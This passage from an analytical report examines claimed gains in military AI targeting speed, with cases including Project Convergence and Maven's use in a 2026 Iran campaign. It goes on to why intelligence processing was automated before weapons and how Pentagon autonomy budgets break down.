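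Scarlet Dragon is also the source of the much-repeated figure of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Army leaders set this as a goal, and the corps doesn't seem to have published a result that meets it. The 1,000 includes decisions to dismiss a target, so it does not mean 1,000 strikes. In the U.S. Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a warrant officer who took part in the December 2025 exercise says Scarlet Dragon has no "defined timelines or deliverables". This helps developers try new ideas but makes results from different years hard to compare.

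### Project Convergence and ASGARD

The most famous claim, that AI cut targeting time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, comes from the US Army's Project Convergence. At Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona on 23 September 2020, satellites photographed the test range and sent the pictures to a ground station in Washington state, where a program called Prometheus picked out possible targets. A second program, FIRESTORM, compared the available weapons and recommended a long-range cannon. An operator approved the choice, and the cannon fired at a target 40 kilometres away.

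According to C4ISRNET (2020), the Army measured the time from when a sensor collected the data to when the order to engage went to the weapon. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, used a longer interval, from detection to the first shot. In Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, he says the Army had some success in doing this in "less than 20 seconds". A U.S. Army article gives 32 seconds for FIRESTORM just to relay the information, which is longer than Murray's figure for the whole sequence. The figures may come from different test runs, or officials may have used the terms loosely.

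None of these intervals includes the shell's flight, which took longer than everything from identifying the target to sending the order. Assuming a 100-second flight, the time to impact fell from about 22 minutes to two, an elevenfold reduction, while the time to the order fell sixtyfold. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who helped run the event, told reporters that it was about the speed of information before anyone pulled the trigger, Fox News reported. That is reasonable to test, but the flight time also matters because the crew of a mobile launcher has until impact to get away.

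Army staff had been working at Yuma for about six weeks, and Murray said people were rewriting software every night to fix problems. He called the equipment "very immature technologies". Roque (2020), who watched the demonstration for Janes, wrote that the Army had "seemingly" reached its 20-second goal. Roque also saw several misfires, which led people to ask whether the network was at fault.

By the 2024 event, Army science adviser Alex Miller was claiming a further hundredfold increase in the speed at which data reached weapons crews. A hundredth of 20 seconds is a fifth of a second, so he can't have been measuring the same interval as in 2020. Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* (2024) reports that he attributed the gain partly to simpler procedures. The Army stopped over-classifying information, which let soldiers send it directly to allies,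 and replaced PowerPoint slides with a shared task board.

Britain's ASGARD links sensors, software and weapons in a similar way. The British Army tested a prototype during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, and officials said it could cut the targeting process from hours to minutes. That claim is imprecise and could mean anything from a fivefold to a hundredfold speedup.

| Exercise | What the clock measured | Claimed change | Were the targets known in advance? | Who reported it |
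|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet Dragon, 2020 to 2024 | A "digital target pass", end points not given | 743 minutes to under 1 minute | First run used an inflatable tank on the corps' own base; later runs unclear | The corps' deputy commander |
| Project Convergence 2020 | Sensor data collected to order sent | 20 minutes to 20 seconds | Unclear, but on the Army's own test range | Army officials |
| Project Convergence 2024 | Passing data to weapons crews, end points not given | Minutes to seconds in some cases | Unclear | An Army science adviser |
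| ASGARD, 2025 | Targeting process, end points not given | Hours to minutes | Unclear | British officials |

All of these reports come from the organisations that ran the exercises. The most realistic test was at Project Convergence in July 2026, when a whole division used the Army's new command software in the California desert against soldiers playing a determined enemy. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) says the software shortens the kill chain but gives no timings, and the division's commander called it "functional but not optimized".

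### The strike rate in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and US Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total at more than 13,000 by 6 April, an average of about 340 a day over 38 days. Harper reports that Stanley gave Maven part of the credit and called the campaign "AI at scale".

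The average hides a large change in pace. Official totals from different dates give approximate daily rates:

| Period | Running total at the end | Targets struck per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Day 2 | More than 1,250 | 250 |
| Days 3 and 4 | More than 2,000 | 375 |
| Days 5 to 13 | About 6,000 | 440 |
| Days 14 to 29 | More than 11,000 | 310 |
| Days 30 to 38 | More than 13,000 | 220 |

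The two-day total comes from WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, and the four-day total comes from a statement that Airwars cites. Central Command gave the others in its fact sheets, including *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026). The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports slightly different numbers for the start of the war (900 targets on the first day, 300 on the second and 500 on the third) but the same steep drop.

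The fourfold drop in strikes after the first day does not mean that Maven slowed down. According to Army Recognition, the first day's attacks used target lists that Central Command had prepared beforehand. HSToday's *Algorithmic Warfare in the Iran Conflict* describes months of intelligence collection before the war. AI may well have helped to build those lists, but the number of strikes on the first day mostly reflects how many aircraft and missiles were ready.

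CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* found that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, by then mostly with cheaper short-range munitions. Small Wars Journal attributes that pace to aircraft maintenance, crews' need for rest and the time it takes to develop new targets. Software like Maven can shorten target development, but not maintenance or rest.

Comparisons with earlier wars don't isolate the effect of AI either. CSIS says in its guide to Maven that the first day's total was ten times what was possible before the system existed, which implies a previous limit of about 100 targets a day. But according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the opening attack was double the scale of the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003. If he was counting targets, the 2003 campaign hit about 500 in a day without Maven.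 The tenfold figure is more plausible for the number of new targets staff can develop in a day than for the number an air force can hit.

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson, who wrote *Project Maven*, says the Maven system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. An anonymous official quoted in her book likewise described a fivefold gain in targeting speed from language models, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Together, these would make the process 50 times faster.

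The 5,000 figure is hard to interpret without a definition of "process". It could be the number of objects the software sorts or the number of complete files a commander could act on. Either way, it is about 15 times the average number of targets struck per day in Iran. If the system worked at that rate during the war, either staff rejected or set aside most of its output, or something other than the supply of possible targets limited the bombing.

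General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, meaning they emerged during the fighting, LatestLY reported. That is just over 100 a day. Forces had to find and strike these targets without a finished plan, so detecting them and matching them with weapons faster could have made a real difference. Forces had more time to prepare for the other 9,000 or so. Caine's figure doesn't show how many of the 4,000 the Americans would have hit without AI. A useful estimate of AI's effect would compare the time from detection to impact for similar targets with and without the software.

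Cooper has claimed that AI cut processes from hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. That is plausible for searching documents or merging sensor reports, but it can't be true of the whole kill chain, because an aircraft still needs many minutes to reach a target.

### The limits of speeding up one stage

Making one stage of targeting much faster can speed up the whole process far less. In a hypothetical case, finding a missile launcher takes 40 minutes, deciding whether to strike takes 10 and delivering the weapon takes 10. Software that makes finding the launcher 20 times faster cuts that stage to two minutes. The total falls from 60 minutes to 22, so the whole process is only about 2.7 times faster.

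Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a stage takes up a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is two-thirds and *s* is 20. Even if finding took no time, the total would still be 20 minutes, because the other two stages haven't changed.

| Illustrative case | Finding | Deciding | Delivery | Total | Deciding as a share of the total |
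|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 min | 10 min | 10 min | 60 min | 17% |
| Finding 20 times faster | 2 min | 10 min | 10 min | 22 min | 45% |
| Finding takes no time | 0 min | 10 min | 10 min | 20 min | 50% |
| Finding 20 times faster, deciding cut to 2 minutes | 2 min | 2 min | 10 min | 14 min | 14% |

The decision takes ten minutes with or without the software, but its share of the total time rises from 17 to 45 per cent once the software is in use. Cutting the decision to two minutes would have saved 13 per cent of the total time before the software, and would save 36 per cent with it. A commander who wants to go faster still will therefore look to shorten the decision next, because ordering a shorter review is much quicker than developing a faster missile, which takes years.

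The example follows a single target. When there are many, finding them faster can make each one wait longer for review. Suppose 20 reviewers each take ten minutes per nomination, so together they finish 120 an hour. If the software nominates 1,000 an hour, 880 are still waiting after the first hour, and clearing them would take more than seven hours even if no more arrived. A launcher near the back of that queue would have moved long before its review. The headquarters could add reviewers, have the software rank or discard nominations, or shorten the review.

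### How much time each reviewer has

If Scarlet Dragon's roughly 20 people reviewed every nomination and met the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, they would have 72,000 seconds of combined working time each hour, or 72 seconds for each nomination. The corps has not said that these 20 people would review every nomination, so this is only an illustration. It also assumes that they take no breaks and do no other work, such as choosing weapons or answering the radio. If two people had to check each nomination, each would have 36 seconds.

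Spending five minutes on each nomination would take 84 people, and spending ten would take 167. The goal for speed therefore conflicts with the reported saving in staff. A force could still use the software to review far more targets than before with a few hundred people, but it would give up part of the hundredfold saving.

An average of 72 seconds per nomination can still leave time to review some of them carefully. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 nominations are easy to dismiss, such as ordinary lorries on a motorway, and take 20 seconds each. That takes 18,000 seconds and leaves 54,000 for the other 100, or nine minutes each. This works if the quick check reliably separates lorries from launchers and staff use it only to reject. If they also approve strikes after 20 seconds, their reviews are as brief as those the Israeli officer described in the dispute over Lavender.

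Manson's figure of 5,000 targets a day is less demanding than the corps' goal. Spread evenly over 24 hours, it comes to about 208 an hour, so 20 people on duty at all times could each spend nearly six minutes on a target. But targets don't arrive evenly, and Central Command doesn't seem to have published how many people did this work in the Iran war. Nor can review time be worked out from the strike rate, because staff may have reviewed a building on the first day's list months before a bomb hit it.

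More time also helps only if people use it to check something. Manson describes an artillery targeter who distrusted the software at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept". He had little idea why it had flagged each object, and more time between clicks would not have told him.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, thinks the time for review is already too short. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the windows for review were "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. He gave no measured times, so this is his informed judgment. In the same article, Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, thinks it matters more whether anyone checks the results afterwards. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged,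 and software that copies existing procedures can repeat such errors faster.

### Moving targets and fixed sites

Speed matters most when a target will soon move. Suppose the launcher in the earlier example stays in one place for 30 minutes after it first becomes visible. A process that takes 60 minutes would miss the launcher, while one that takes 22 minutes would finish with eight minutes to spare. The commander could use those eight minutes to check the target again and still strike in time, whereas cutting the process to 14 minutes would make no difference to this launcher. Faster finding can therefore give people more time to decide, provided the force sets its deadline by how long the target will stay rather than striking as fast as it can.

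Murray justified Project Convergence by saying that tens of minutes had probably been good enough against Iraq but would not be against Russia or China. Coffman gave a more specific reason in 2024, Defense One reported. He said possible enemies have so many missiles that the Army can't rely on shooting them down in flight and has to destroy the launchers before they fire.

The American campaign against Iran's missile launchers was a real test of fast targeting. The Hudson Institute cites Pentagon estimates that Iranian missile salvos fell by 86 per cent, from about 350 missiles a day initially to about 50. Fast targeting may have contributed, but so may strikes on storage sites and Iranian decisions to save missiles. CSIS found that launches rebounded slightly after the first steep fall. Iran could still fire after three weeks of bombing, so the Americans had not found every launcher, even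 with a very fast kill chain.

Saving 38 minutes usually gains nothing when the target is a bunker or a runway, because it will be in the same place tomorrow. Staff could use that time to check that the site still matches its description in the file. Media reports have blamed outdated intelligence for the American strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war. The school was a fixed site, so staff could have checked it before the war began.

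Speed sometimes matters against fixed targets too. Commanders may want to hit air defences, headquarters and missile depots within the same few hours, before the enemy can move people and equipment out. But planners can prepare most of such an attack in advance, as the Americans did for the first day in Iran. Speed also matters when the target is a general who is visiting a headquarters for only an hour.

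A force can also run out of fixed sites to attack. O'Connor cites sources from the news site Axios as saying that, by July, Cooper had told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted". Software that nominates buildings faster is of little use to a force that has already hit most of those it considers worth attacking, and may even encourage it to fill the list with less important ones. Feldstein argues that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory, and Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in November.

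Some of the most useful time AI saved in the war was in warning pilots rather than choosing targets. The Washington Institute reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, said AI had cut the time to get intelligence about Iranian threats into American cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This figure, too, is a commander's own claim. But a pilot flying towards an air-defence battery could clearly use a warning 20 minutes sooner, and a false alarm would usually lead to nothing worse than a detour.

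## Why intelligence processing came before weapons

The Pentagon first used deep learning in a war to count objects. In December 2017, a little over six months after it was funded, Project Maven delivered its first algorithms to intelligence analysts on drone missions against Islamic State. Allen (2017), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the project's cost at about $70 million. As far as outsiders can tell, the same kind of software has reached weapons more slowly. Some of the likely reasons are hard to remove and others are already weakening, which affects whether weapons will catch up.

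### More video than analysts could watch

The simplest explanation is that militaries collected more data than their analysts could review. According to Allen, a team working around the clock in 2017 could get through only a fraction of one drone's data, although thousands of people did this work. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that analysts typically spent 16 hours a day watching video. Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a day's imagery, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year. This overstates the shortage, because nobody needs to study every picture of open sea, but hiring could not have closed even a much smaller gap.

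Cukor's remark that his people spent 97 per cent of their time getting data together suggests that they needed faster data gathering more than faster analysis. If analysis took the other 3 per cent, software that did it instantly would save only that 3 per cent, while halving the time spent gathering data would save almost half. Gathering data faster mainly required common formats and connected databases. Stanley calls Maven's original idea, that models could sift the video and alert analysts, "correct but insufficient" because the analysts' systems were still unconnected. The team then sent engineers to work beside the analysts and design tools around their work.

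Different forces also have different needs. American drones over Iraq and Syria in 2017 mostly had working radio links, so a drone that chose its own targets would have solved no urgent problem. Russian jamming has given Ukraine a strong reason to want drones that can finish an attack without a link, and Bondar found that Ukraine's most significant AI advances were in autonomous systems. Need therefore explains well why the United States used AI for intelligence processing before weapons, but it doesn't imply that every military must follow that order.

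### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI, and the political scientist Jon Lindsay offer an explanation of why machine learning was able to help analysts, who were in short supply. Their *International Security* article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), treats machine learning as a cheap way to make predictions, in the statistical sense of filling in missing information. Labelling a picture is a prediction in this sense because the software infers what an object is from its pixels.

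Besides a prediction, a decision requires data, an action, and judgment about how good or bad each outcome would be. When software makes predictions easier to produce, good data and judgment become more valuable, because decisions still depend on them and the software doesn't supply them.

Suppose a detector gives a 31 per cent chance that the lorry on the forest road is a missile launcher. Acting on that prediction makes sense if

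*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

where *p* is the chance that the lorry is a launcher, *B* the benefit of acting if it is, and *C* the cost of acting if it isn't. If the action is to show the picture to an analyst, a mistake wastes a minute. Someone who thinks finding a launcher is worth 100 such minutes should want an alert whenever *p* is above about 1 per cent. If the action is to fire, and a commander thinks that killing a timber driver is 20 times as bad as destroying a launcher is good, *p* must be above 95 per cent. The same prediction is good enough for an alert but nowhere near good enough for a strike.

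The detector estimates *p*, but people have to decide *B* and *C*, which both depend on politics. Before a war, *C* includes the risk that the other side will treat the strike as an attack. Once a war begins, destroying the launcher is worth more, so the threshold for striking falls even if the video is the same.

People can sometimes settle these values in advance. If a missile is flying at a warship and no airliners are nearby, a captain can decide beforehand that the ship should shoot it down. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that machines can take over such tasks, provided the data are also good. Their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), sorts military work by these two conditions:

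| Data | Judgment | What they expect | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Easy to define | Machines have the advantage | Logistics and administration |
| Plentiful | Difficult | People and software work together | Intelligence and planning |
| Sparse | Easy to define | Automation is risky | Targeting error |
| Sparse | Difficult | People have the advantage | Strategy and command |

"Targeting error" includes an autonomous weapon firing on civilians it has mistaken for the enemy. The table fits the American order of intelligence before weapons, but logistics should have come before both. The trade site OODA Loop quotes Lindsay as saying people should look at "personnel systems, administration, logistics, and repairs" instead of killer robots. Yet Stanley admits the Pentagon lags in logistics. Even plentiful data can be unusable. Maven started with video from three types of drone,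 whereas a supply forecast may need records from several services and hundreds of companies.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that when AI agents built on language models merge battlefield data, human judgment in that part of the kill chain no longer has much effect. This is compatible with Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, because judgment can become more valuable without armies supplying more of it. If the Israeli officer's account of 20-second checks is accurate, an army responded to a large number of predictions by applying very little judgment to each.

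### Orderly offices and disorderly wars

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, extends the argument from single decisions to institutions. He argues that commercial AI works well because businesses operate under laws, technical standards and shared expectations, which keep data consistent and goals clear. He examines eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, taken from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. These include many past examples, clear feedback and a pattern that changes slowly. But wars are rare, goals are disputed, and enemies deliberately change their methods. Of the eight conditions, only tolerance for error looks easier to meet in war, and even that is not met in nuclear operations or a hostage rescue.

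Lindsay therefore expects military AI to do best where armed forces most resemble a civilian bureaucracy, such as in an analysis centre, where shifts of people watch similar footage and file standard reports. An older example is British radar in the Second World War. Goldman and Grossman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, describe the "Tizzy angle", a simple rule for plotting a fighter's course towards a German bomber. When controllers knew the bomber's altitude, the rule raised the interception rate to about 90 per cent and saved several minutes. Without such procedures, radar data would have been much less useful.

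Intelligence work, however, is orderly only while the enemy can't disrupt it. War on the Rocks (2026) describes Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew one side's strikes away from the real forces. The deceived side reportedly lost about half its strength, though few details are public. Islamic State in 2017 was a much easier test of this work than China would be.

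Lindsay also doubts that "military AI" is a useful category and prefers to compare specific tasks. Steering a weapon towards a vehicle that a person has already chosen is a narrow task with a clear goal, so his theory gives no reason to expect militaries to automate it late merely because it involves a weapon.

### Labels, testing and computing power

Before Maven began, experts from industry and universities advised the Pentagon to find a narrow problem with plenty of data, where lives weren't at stake and an occasional failure wouldn't be disastrous. Drone video met this description, but it had to be labelled before it could be used for training. Allen reports that people labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first data sets, and the team wanted a million by the end of January 2018. Ready-made training data therefore can't explain why video came first. Weapon designers could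 also reuse many of those labels, since a munition's camera has to recognise the same vehicles.

Mistakes are easier to correct in intelligence processing than in autonomous weapons. Maven's developers gave analysts unfinished versions and revised them when the analysts found problems. If the software wrongly labels a timber lorry with a yellow box, an analyst can reject the label in a few seconds and the error can become a new training example, whereas a shot at the lorry can't be undone. But the analyst's correction helps only if it comes before the label leads to a strike. Allen wrote in 2017 that using software to count cars raised few ethical problems, but warned that the same video could also help decide whether a person was a lawful target.

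Weapons are also harder to test. Lindsay revives an argument by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for an automated defence against ballistic missiles. Parnas pointed out that military software became reliable through repairs in the field, and that programmers sometimes flew out to ships by helicopter to make them. A missile defence would have to work the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes, against missiles and decoys whose behaviour nobody could know beforehand. The argument is strong for weapons built for a war that hasn't started, but weaker in Ukraine, where developers can learn from the previous day's flights. The senior review under Directive 3000.09 can also delay American autonomous weapons.

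Computing power was another constraint. Stanley's statement outlines three sizes of military computing centre, and even the smallest, meant for use near the front, can draw up to one megawatt. A small drone's computer shares a battery with the motors. If it can use 20 watts, the centre has up to 50,000 times as much power. The drone therefore can't run the largest language models, but recognising a vehicle takes far less computing, so this limit explains less now than it did in 2017.

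Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that autonomy is most valuable when communications fail, which is also when current models are most fragile and no person can step in. Better chips won't solve this problem. The group wants Congress to require human involvement in decisions to kill, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the problem is real because an enemy that jams communications will probably also use decoys and camouflage.

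### Buying software and defending it in public

Armed forces can buy software quickly and update it while people use it. Stanley says his office has cut the time to award some contracts from years to as little as 45 days since July 2025. Maven predates that change and relied instead on a six-person team, help from a Pentagon office for commercial technology and a willingness to field unfinished products. Armed forces can also buy hardware quickly. Stanley wants the Pentagon to copy Ukraine's drone industry, which makes millions of aircraft a year, many for less than $1,000, and quickly adapts them to new problems at the front.

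Technology companies also had products close to what Maven needed. Katrina Manson writes in a book extract published in Breaking Defense (2026) that Amazon and Microsoft, known for online shopping and office software, now work on Maven. Palantir was on its way out of the Pentagon when it won its first Maven contract. Manson also quotes a 2017 draft paper in which Cukor wrote that government should help venture capitalists profit from their investments. Few of these companies made munitions, so a programme built around them was likely to produce software for analysts.

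Officials expected less opposition to intelligence software than to autonomous weapons. Allen writes that the Pentagon chose drone video partly to avoid the harder ethical questions about automated war. Google's employees objected anyway, and the company left Project Maven. A dispute in 2026 is better evidence that companies treat support and weapons differently. CSIS reports that Anthropic's model Claude was already part of Maven when the company refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But companies can change their positions, and Google has since agreed to provide its technology on classified networks.

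### What outsiders can see

Intelligence processing may appear to have come first partly because weapons programmes are more secret. Palantir publishes demonstrations of its software to attract customers, but a force that explained how its munitions recognise a launcher would help the enemy build better decoys. According to TechYes, which reposted an interview with Manson, her book reveals American programmes for fully autonomous weapons, including an explosive-laden jet ski that can find and destroy targets on its own. There may be other programmes that no journalist has found.

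Secrecy also covers intelligence software, though, since neither the American nor the Israeli military says which strikes began with a software suggestion. Some weapons work is public. Stanley told Congress about Swarm Forge, a programme for semi-autonomous drone swarms, and about multi-billion-dollar spending on unmanned systems. A policy brief, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that early work on military AI mostly examined its use in weapons, so researchers were more likely to overlook intelligence software. They could still have missed well-kept secrets about weapons, but their focus makes visibility a weak explanation for the whole pattern of intelligence processing coming first.

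What people count as AI probably distorts the picture more. *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, by Cummings, Lin-Greenberg and colleagues, quotes the Pentagon's definition of AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that normally require human intelligence. An air-defence system that recognises a missile and fires according to fixed rules arguably meets that definition, but people rarely call it AI because it doesn't learn from data. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's own history, machines first took over movement and firepower in the industrial age, then the collection of information, and only recently its interpretation. Militaries applied machine learning to intelligence first, but many weapons had automatic modes long before Maven.

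### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The U.S. military seems to have used AI for intelligence processing before weapons mainly because it had too few analysts and because people could correct mistakes before anyone fired. Politics and procurement also contributed, but it is hard to say how much.

The Pentagon's overdue revision of Directive 3000.09 could help show whether the approval process or reliability has held back autonomous weapons. If the new text drops the senior review and these weapons enter service within months, approval was probably the obstacle. If the review is dropped and little changes, reliability is the more likely one. Knowing when Russia and China fielded each technology would also help. Neither government faces much public protest from its technology workers, so if both also fielded intelligence software first, American politics can't be the main reason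 it came before weapons.

Testing Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory requires knowing when militaries adopted AI for each task. The theory predicts early adoption for tasks with good data and settled goals, even inside weapons, and late adoption for tasks with poor data or disputed goals, even at headquarters. Lavender is hard to reconcile with this prediction, because deciding who belongs to an armed group involves unreliable data and difficult judgment, yet Israel reportedly gave the task to this software and relied heavily on the results. The theory may be right about where AI works well but still predict poorly where armies use it.

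Wreckage would be the best check on whether public reports reflect how widely weapons use AI. Ukrainian and Russian engineers can open captured drones and look for a processor and software that recognise targets, whatever the makers have advertised or concealed. Counting such drones in a random sample every few months would show how quickly target recognition is spreading, though it would miss weapons that neither side has used.

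## What military AI budgets and contracts buy

For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems", about 70 per cent of it for aerial drones. This appears to contradict King's claim that military AI is concentrated in intelligence and targeting support, but whether it does depends on what kind of funding each figure covers and how much of a drone counts as AI.

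### From a request to a payment

A budget request is the amount of money the Pentagon asks Congress for. Each year Congress passes an authorization act, which sets out what programmes may receive, and an appropriations act, which provides the money. The Pentagon *obligates* money when it signs a contract or places an order, and spends it when it pays the supplier. A programme can end up with less than the Pentagon requested at any of these steps.

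For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon also split its request in two. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), $1.1 trillion was to go through the yearly process, while $350 billion depended on reconciliation, a separate procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The Pentagon can be slow to commit money granted this way. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the Pentagon had obligated only half of an earlier reconciliation package almost a year after it passed.

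A contract's ceiling is the most the government may order under it, and actual orders can be far smaller. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a Brookings Institution study, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found that federal AI contracts had a potential value of $91.8 billion, of which agencies had obligated $7.2 billion, or about 8 per cent. The Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. According to Toh and Ayoub (2026) in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, the partnership never produced an effective prototype, and the Army reassigned the contract to Anduril. Any total that includes the $22 billion therefore counts a lot of money the Army may never spend.

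Agencies with intelligence missions can also keep some or all of their AI spending secret. The secret spending probably includes more for intelligence software than for drones, so published spending figures may understate the evidence for King's case, though they also leave out secret weapons programmes.

### The fiscal 2026 request

The breakdown of the $13.4 billion comes from a senior defence official who briefed reporters anonymously in June 2025. DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* quotes the official's figures, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported the same ones:

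| Category | Amount | Share of $13.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Aerial drones | $9.4 billion | 70% |
| Vessels on the surface | $1.7 billion | 13% |
| Underwater systems | $734 million | 5% |
| Ground vehicles | $210 million | 2% |
| Software that connects and runs these systems | $1.2 billion | 9% |

The parts add up to $13.2 billion, which presumably differs from the stated total because of rounding. That total was about 1.3 per cent of a $1.01 trillion defence request.

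The Pentagon's detailed budget documents do not list autonomy funding in one place. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) describes an analysis based on a search of the documents for the terms "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated". The results of such a search include drones flown remotely by pilots as well as drones that fly themselves. An official labelled the largest category, at $9.4 billion, "unmanned and remotely-operated aerial vehicles", so that figure doesn't show how much the Pentagon wanted to spend on autonomous flight, let alone on autonomous weapons. The Navy's plans that year included three MQ-25s, unmanned tankers that refuel other aircraft.

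A larger problem is that the $13.4 billion isn't a budget for AI. Toh and Ayoub point out that it covers much more than the cost of putting AI into vehicles, but leaves out AI in other surveillance and weapons systems, maintenance forecasts and office work. The $1.2 billion for software is for running the vehicles, so it doesn't measure spending on decision support. The 70 and 9 per cent shares therefore compare drones with drone software, and can't show how spending on weapons compares with spending on systems like Maven.

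### How much of a drone is AI

Suppose an attack drone costs $30,000. The airframe, motor, battery, camera and warhead cost $27,000, and the onboard computer and recognition software cost $3,000. An army that buys 10,000 of them spends $300 million on AI-enabled drones but only $30 million on AI. A report on military AI could correctly use either figure.

The same choice changes the fiscal 2026 total a great deal. The four categories of vehicle come to about $12 billion. The percentages in this table are invented, since the Pentagon doesn't seem to publish the real share:

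| Share of vehicle costs counted as AI | AI in vehicles | Autonomy software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $12.0 billion | $1.2 billion | $13.2 billion |
| 20% | $2.4 billion | $1.2 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 10% | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 5% | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion |

A comparison of spending on autonomous weapons and decision support should treat hardware the same way on both sides. Counting the whole vehicle as autonomous weapons spending can be justified, because a recognition model can't attack anything without a munition to carry it, and a force that wants a thousand autonomous weapons has to pay for a thousand airframes. By the same logic, decision support spending should include the satellites, radars and surveillance drones that supply Maven with data, which cost far more than the software. Counting the airframes but not the satellites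 would bias the comparison toward autonomous weapons.

Once developers have trained a model to recognise tanks, installing it on another 10,000 drones costs little beyond the onboard computers, but the airframes for those drones cost about as much as the first 10,000 did. The share of drone spending that goes to software can therefore fall even as more drones use it.

### Maven's contract

Palantir's Maven contract had a ceiling of $480 million in 2024, and CSIS reports that the ceiling passed $1 billion in May 2025. Toh and Ayoub write that the Pentagon plans to raise spending on the Maven Smart System to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. That figure is close to the ceiling, so it may be the limit on orders rather than a forecast of spending. Over five years, it would average about $260 million a year.

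CSIS found that the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request includes $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, a related program for managing battles across the services. That is almost nine times the yearly average under the ceiling, but it covers two programs and is only a request, so it doesn't show that Maven's own budget has grown ninefold. The move to a program of record should make Maven's funding more reliable. In his memo, Feinberg promised "stable funding and resourcing", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

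Maven still costs far less than a single aircraft programme, the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are drones meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. Toh and Ayoub report a forecast of $8.9 billion for these drones from 2025 to 2029. That is about seven times the figure for Maven over roughly the same period, although much of it will pay for airframes and engines.

Spending is a poor guide to how much militaries use a system, however. If Maven cost $260 million a year and had 100,000 users, it would cost about $2,600 per user each year. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) reports that the Army plans to buy about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. A year of Maven for one user would cost a little less than one small drone, which might last a single flight. The Maven figure is rough, because it is based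 on a contract ceiling rather than actual spending, and other contracts may pay for some licences. Even so, a force could rely on decision support every day and still spend far more on drones.

### The request for $54.6 billion

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group oversees the development of drones and other unmanned systems. It took over Replicator, a Biden-era initiative to produce thousands of cheap, disposable drones and weapons. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) suggests this was the largest one-year increase for any defence program or office.

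Much of that increase comes from moving money between offices. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, training and maintenance. DefenseScoop (2026) therefore compares it with the previous year's $13.4 billion, an increase of about fourfold.

Even that comparison is generous, because the new total covers more. Military Times gives this breakdown of the $53.6 billion that the Pentagon sought through reconciliation:

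- $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems
- $14.4 billion to defend against other people's drones
- $13.5 billion for contested logistics, which means supplying forces under attack
- $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy
- $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel

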